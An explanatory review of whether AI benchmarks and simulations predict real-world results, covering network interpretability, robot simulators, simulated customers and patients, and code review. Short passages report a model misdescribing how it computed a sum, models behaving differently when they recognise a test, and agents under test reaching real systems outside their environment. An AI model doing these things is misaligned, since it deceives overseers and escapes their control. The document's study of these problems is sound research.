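$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

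Here $F$ is the force between two bodies, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant. The researchers trained the network further to predict this force. For our solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on 10,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was close to Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance.

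For comparison, a model given the masses, speeds and positions directly led to the correct law in every sample. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because a planet's orbit reveals very little about its mass. If a planet were twice as heavy, the sun would pull it twice as hard, but it would follow almost the same path. The network may therefore have lacked the masses as well as the law. This explanation is weaker for our own solar system, where the sample of true forces could have made up for the missing masses.

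### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how ordinary language models solve problems such as "226 − 68 =". In two Llama 3 models and two older ones, they found individual neurons that respond to narrow patterns in the numbers and slightly raise the scores of answers that fit, rather than a general procedure or a stored table of answers. One neuron becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. As a simplified example, suppose a second neuron favors answers that end in 8 and a third favors answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the correct answer, fits all three patterns.

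The researchers tested this "bag of heuristics" by switching off all the neurons that followed a particular rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems where that rule applied, and by less on other problems. The models made mistakes because the applicable rules gave the correct answer slightly less support, not because too few rules applied. The support was weaker partly because some neurons fail to respond to problems that fit their pattern.

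These models had to answer without writing out their steps, and they treat a number such as 226 as a single symbol, which makes it hard to work digit by digit as people do. A model that writes out its steps or reads one digit at a time might use a different method.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, and combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. A model can therefore misdescribe its method even when it answers correctly.

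### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) suggests that ordinary training tends to produce badly organized networks. In a "fractured" representation, several disconnected mechanisms do the work of one. For example, a network might do arithmetic one way in calculus problems and another way in physics problems, so improving one would not improve the other. In an "entangled" representation, things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing a person's hair color in a picture also changes the leaves in the background.

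The main evidence in "Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" comes from two small networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and returns its color. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to copy the finished picture. Inside the Picbreeder network, neurons often correspond to recognizable parts or symmetries of the image, and changing one connection tends to alter the picture in a meaningful way. The network trained by gradient descent is much less orderly.

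The two networks give the same output for every pixel, so neither draws this skull more reliably. Their difference in organization could matter when someone modifies a network or trains it on something new. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) examines whether better organization protects old abilities during new training, but it also uses Picbreeder networks. Kumar and colleagues present their hypothesis as a position to discuss, and small networks that each draw one picture are weak evidence about large language models. The taxi network is a more direct example of harm from entanglement, because overlapping intersections caused many of its illegal turns.

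### Are world models and heuristics rivals?

The Othello network fits both the "world model" and "bag of heuristics" explanations. Researchers can edit its internal representation of the board and change its moves, and a 2024 analysis that Nikankin and colleagues cite found that it predicts legal moves with many heuristics. These explanations are compatible because a network can use many narrow rules to work out the board or to find the legal moves on it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves its structure. This description doesn't specify how many rules a network uses to produce the mapping.

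Like the Llama models, the clock network combines partial evidence, since each of its five clocks favors several answers. But its clocks work for every pair of numbers, while some of Llama's rules have gaps. A single scale from patchy rules to a complete model isn't enough to compare networks, because how accurately a network represents something is separate from how reliably it uses that representation. The random-route taxi network has an accurate map but uses it unreliably, while the shortest-route network has a poor map but is excellent at ordinary routes. This fits the graded accounts of understanding, which look at the mechanism behind a particular answer.

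### Does better internal structure predict robustness?

Beckmann and colleagues' comparison of five taxi networks provides some of the most direct evidence on this question. The last network in the table also learned to predict its own next internal state.

| Training routes and network | Intersections read reliably | Moves with correct next intersection | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
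| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random, large network | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| Random, small network | 99.7% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
| Random, small network, extra objective | 99.9% | 94.8% | 78.5% |

The networks with good maps handled detours far better than those with poor ones. But they had also trained on wandering routes, which resemble detours, so practice may have helped them directly. Among the three networks trained on random routes, the large one represented the streets more accurately than the first small one but completed fewer detours, because it lost track of its position about three times as often. The strongest evidence that internal structure affects robustness is still the experiment in which strengthening the position signal improved the results.

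In a related Othello experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network further on small sets of arbitrary labels for boards, then checked whether each network gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. Networks that did better on this test also learned new tasks about the board more successfully, such as judging which color had more discs. This supports a link between structure and transfer, but the researchers inferred the structure from the networks' answers without examining their internal workings.

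Researchers know what a correct internal model of a street grid or a board game should contain. They seldom know this for a language model that answers customers or writes software. Nanda and colleagues had to do a lot of manual work to analyze even the one-layer clock network.

A better test would use networks that were trained on the same data and differ only in their random seed, like the 50 image classifiers whose scores on pixelated photos varied so much. Researchers would examine the networks and predict which would do best on altered photos before testing them.

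## Whether simulated results predict results with real people and real work

Engineers can check whether a simulated test predicts real results without looking inside the network. They give the same systems the same tasks in simulation and in the real world, then compare the scores. Roboticists have done this for years, and researchers have recently begun to do it for language models by replacing simulated customers and patients with people.

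### Ranking robots

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) describes an early test of whether simulated results predict how well real robots navigate to a given point in a room. The researchers built a virtual copy of a real space and ran the same trials in both. At first, simulated success had a correlation of only 0.18 with real success, so the simulator was almost useless for comparing policies. Tuning its settings raised the correlation to 0.844. One setting that matters is whether a robot that hits an obstacle slides along it, as happens in many physics engines. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) turned sliding off so that policies couldn't exploit it to get around obstacles.

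Correlations between simulated and real results are now often much higher. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between a learned simulator's results for eight policies and a leaderboard of results from real robots. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for picking up objects, using 752 real trials. Its results for opening and closing things are less certain because fewer real trials were available.

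As the mug policies showed, a simulator can have a high correlation and still put the wrong policy first. Many roboticists therefore also report the mean maximum rank violation, a measure they take from SIMPLER, a 2024 project on testing robot policies in simulation. *SimFoundry* (2026) explains how it works. For each policy, researchers find the others that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, take the largest real difference among them, and average these differences over all $N$ policies. With simulated scores $s$ and real scores $r$, this is

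$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|r_i-r_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(s_i<s_j)\neq(r_i<r_j)\big]$$

where the last factor is 1 if simulation and reality disagree about the order of policies $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. The simulator puts mug policy A above B, although B is 20 points better in reality. A and B each contribute 0.20 and C contributes nothing, so the average is 0.13. A perfect ranking would give 0.

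Correlation and rank violation can give different answers about which simulator is better. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) compares simulators on a task where a robot threads a rope through a clip. A standard simulator had a correlation of 0.237 and a rank violation of 0.270. The new simulator without its color correction had a better correlation, 0.714, but a worse rank violation, 0.343.

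### Why success rates are harder to predict

*GSWorld* (2025) gives success rates for two policies, ACT and π0, that had trained only on real data:

| Task | ACT, simulated | ACT, real | π0, simulated | π0, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place box | 44% | 50% | 52% | 60% |
| Pour sauce | 28% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Stack cans | 42% | 50% | 32% | 40% |
| Arrange cans | 48% | 60% | 50% | 60% |

The simulator scores the better policy higher on all three tasks where the two policies' real results differ, but every simulated score is 6 to 20 points too low. Perhaps the simulated images differed slightly from the images both policies were trained on. An error that affects both policies does little harm to the ranking, but it matters when a customer asks whether the robot will succeed 60% of the time.

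*DREAM* (2026) found the same pattern on two tasks. Its simulator ranked three policies in the correct order, but the simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points too low. The error varies between simulators, so engineers can't correct every simulated score by adding the same number of points. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies did slightly better in simulation than in reality, and in *WorldComposer* (2026), simulated and real success rates were close.

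Some of these rankings are also weaker evidence than they seem. Random guessing would put three policies in the right order one time in six. The real-world scores are uncertain too, because robot trials are slow and few are run. *Interactive World Simulator* uses 20 starting positions for each task, and ten successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 27% to 73%. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates one correlation over 16 combinations of method and task, because four methods per task are too few for a stable result. Such a correlation can be high just because some tasks are hard both in simulation and in reality, even if the simulator is poor at predicting which method is best.

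A simulator that predicts how often a system succeeds may still fail to predict how often it violates safety rules. In *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of robot arms, simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.91, but the correlation for safety violation rates was 0.09. The simulator therefore gave no useful indication of which policies would have accidents most often, though it did show what kind of accident to expect. For example, one policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer both in simulation and on the real robot.

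### Simulated customers and real ones

Developers of customer-service agents have a similar problem when a language model plays the customer. In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, the simulated customer receives written instructions, for example to return an air purifier. The agent looks up the order and changes a database, and a program checks whether the final database is correct.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people in the United States. They kept the same agent, GPT-5.2, and ran all 165 tasks, with three conversations for each. They then had 31 language models play the same customers.

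To measure how closely each model resembled the people, they averaged six scores from 0 to 100. Four cover behavior: style, how customers share information, how they ask and answer questions, and how they react when something goes wrong. The other two compare the agent's success rates and the customers' ratings of the agent. For each type of behavior, such as using polite words, the researchers compared the model's rate $M$ with the human rate $H$:

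$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times100$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives it a score of 48. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best overall score of the 31 models, 76.0, although the 31 included newer and more capable models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

In the air purifier task, for example, the person typed only a name and a ZIP code when the agent asked for identification. GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences and added, without being asked, that it didn't remember its order number. The person took eight turns to finish the task, compared with three for GPT-4o.

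The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable one. It did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models followed the instructions badly. For example, one sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

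The results don't clearly show that making a simulator talk more like a person brings its results closer to those with real people. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty and compared success rates at each level. Between different groups of people, the rates differed by an average of 8.1 points. Rates with GPT-4o as the simulator differed from those with people by 9.6 points, only slightly more, even though GPT-4o scored just 31.5 out of 100 for style. GPT-5.1 scored 47.3 for style, but its rates were off by 17.2 points.

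In a small experiment with 50 tasks, researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. It became less polite, as they wanted, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. The average error in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

### Tasks that looked impossible

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated customers can also make an agent look worse than it is. They ran each of τ-bench's shopping tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each success rate from 0% to 100%, and had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer.

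| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Tasks | 165, airline and shop | 18, shop only |
| Success with simulated customers | Usually above the human figure, up to 77.8% | 50% on average, by design |
| Success with people in the United States | 63.6% | 45.2% |

The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulations. The overall averages, 50% in simulation and 45.2% with Americans, are fairly close because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. At a typical difficulty level, the simulation was off by about 15 percentage points.

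Luck probably explains part of the underestimate. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs ($0.8^5\approx0.33$), so some tasks at the 0% level would have looked easier even in a second round of simulation. Luck is less likely to explain the overestimate. The same agent and simulated customer succeeded in about 68% of all the shopping tasks, so repeating the 60% tasks would be more likely to raise the score than to lower it. With only three tasks at each level, the exact sizes of these errors are uncertain.

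The simulation was also less accurate for some people than for others, which a developer who tested only with simulated customers would not see. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. The simulation was off by 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with the first group and 33.4% with the second.

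A developer who relies on simulated customers might also fix the wrong thing. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people, and judged who had caused each failure. They attributed 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers to the agent, compared with 24.5% of those with people. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the customer, who had often misunderstood the task or done only part of it. Checking whether the customer has forgotten anything might therefore help an agent more than reducing its own mistakes.

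Neither study had people talk to several different agents, so we don't know whether tests with simulated customers rank agents correctly, as good robot simulators do for robot policies. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

### Medical advice

People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms also have to decide what to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants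 to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home.

The researchers also gave the scenarios to the models directly and had language models play the patients. The table shows averages over the three models, except in the last row, which gives an upper limit for each model.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
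| Models alone, with the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as people with a chatbot, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Much of the models' knowledge did not reach people's answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations with people, compared with 95% when given the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. People also often failed to use a correct suggestion. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. People listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the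 suggestions at random.

The models were partly at fault. When two people described a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Exam questions did not reveal these problems. The models sometimes scored above 80% on questions about the same conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using them got the scenario right. Simulated patients weren't much better as a guide. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either all ten times or never, while real people's choices varied. When GPT-4o's simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real people did only about 3 points better. For naming conditions, simulated and real results were unrelated. Ten scenarios per model are too few to measure this precisely, but the results give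 no reason to trust the simulation.

The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or might panic. The trial ran from August to October 2024, so the models were old by the time the results appeared, and nobody seems to have repeated it with newer ones. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, on questions about breathing problems, without any conversations with patients. GPT-5.5 did best, but every model sometimes underestimated how urgent a case was.

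*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) criticizes tests of this kind because they begin after somebody has already turned the patient's story into a clear case. A newer model might reduce the first loss by asking better questions and doing that work itself. The second loss depends on whether people recognize and follow good advice, and improving a model's medical knowledge won't necessarily reduce it.

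### Code that maintainers would accept

A real-world test of a code change is whether the people who maintain the software accept it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified, the set of coding problems that OpenAI audited. The fixes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on three of the benchmark's 12 projects and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

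Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own past decisions. METR therefore mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose fixes were accepted 34% of the time would get 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the benchmark scores. Maintainers would not have accepted about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests.

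Some were only badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others didn't solve the reported problem or broke something else. The difference may therefore be smaller for a company that cares only whether the code works.

METR counted any fix that failed the automatic tests as one that maintainers would have rejected. OpenAI's audit found tests that reject correct fixes, which would make METR's estimate of the gap too large. METR checked 27 problems for such tests and found them in one. The true rate could be as high as about 19%, so the two findings don't conflict, but METR's correction for these errors is uncertain.

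Each model had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems with style. So METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. It concludes that someone who takes a 60% benchmark score to mean that an agent resolves 60% of real problems will overestimate how useful the agent is without further help.

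Programmers who use agents at work can give that help. Epoch AI, a research institute, examined changes that 41 of the main contributors made to OpenAI's public Codex project. It had three language models estimate how long an experienced programmer would need to write each change without AI. By these estimates, the contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8.2% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 1% in the second half of 2025.

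These changes had all passed the project's review, so they are evidence of real work rather than test performance. But they don't show how much time AI saved, because without AI the programmers would have built less or something simpler. The estimates also varied widely. For a typical change, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest.

### Systems that recognize a test

All these comparisons are harder to interpret if a system can tell it is being tested. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) cites evidence that language models can change their behavior when they recognize a test. A model might be more careful in a test than in use, or it might take risks because it believes nothing it does has real consequences. That belief can be wrong, since some agents under test in 2026 reached real systems outside the test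 environment.

### When real use goes better than the test

Automatic checks can also make an agent look worse to developers than it does to customers. When τ-bench scored a conversation as a failure in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people judged it successful 70.6% of the time. They may have missed some mistakes, since a customer doesn't see the whole database. However, τ-bench requires a particular final database state, so it fails a different solution even if the customer is happy with it. People also judged a third of the conversations that τ-bench scored as successes to be failures or only partly successful.

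A test can understate a model's accuracy by restricting how the model answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's medical chatbot, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Their prompts told it to answer with one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried similar prompts on five general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then rewrote the cases as messages a patient might send. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.1%.

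The biggest effect came from the letters. The researchers gave each model the same severe asthma case 25 times with a choice of letters and 25 times without:

| Model | Correct with letters | Correct in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 25 |

Three of the models recommended emergency care in their own words but usually chose a letter for less urgent care. This is good evidence that the format caused failures in this case, but weaker evidence about real patients, because the researchers wrote the messages themselves, couldn't test ChatGPT Health, and used two of the tested models to judge the free-text answers. When they removed the exam instructions from Ramaswamy and colleagues' own prompts, some models improved and others got worse. Even with the more natural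 messages, the models were wrong about 30% of the time.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's medical chatbot AMIE, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with real patients. Its earlier successes had been with actors playing patients. AMIE interviewed 100 people by text in the days before their appointments at a Boston clinic. Its list of possible diagnoses included the eventual one in 90% of cases, and evaluators who didn't know which lists came from AMIE rated them about as highly as the clinicians' lists. The clinicians' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's.

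This result is much better than expected from the British trial, and the interview may be part of the reason. AMIE asks about symptoms, looks for gaps in the story and checks its summary with the patient, so less depends on what people think to mention. But the 90% describes AMIE's list, not what patients concluded from it, so the closest figure in the British trial is the 69% of conversations in which a model mentioned a relevant condition. The clinic had also screened out anyone who needed emergency care. A physician watched every conversation and could have stopped it if the patient seemed at risk, but no physician had to.
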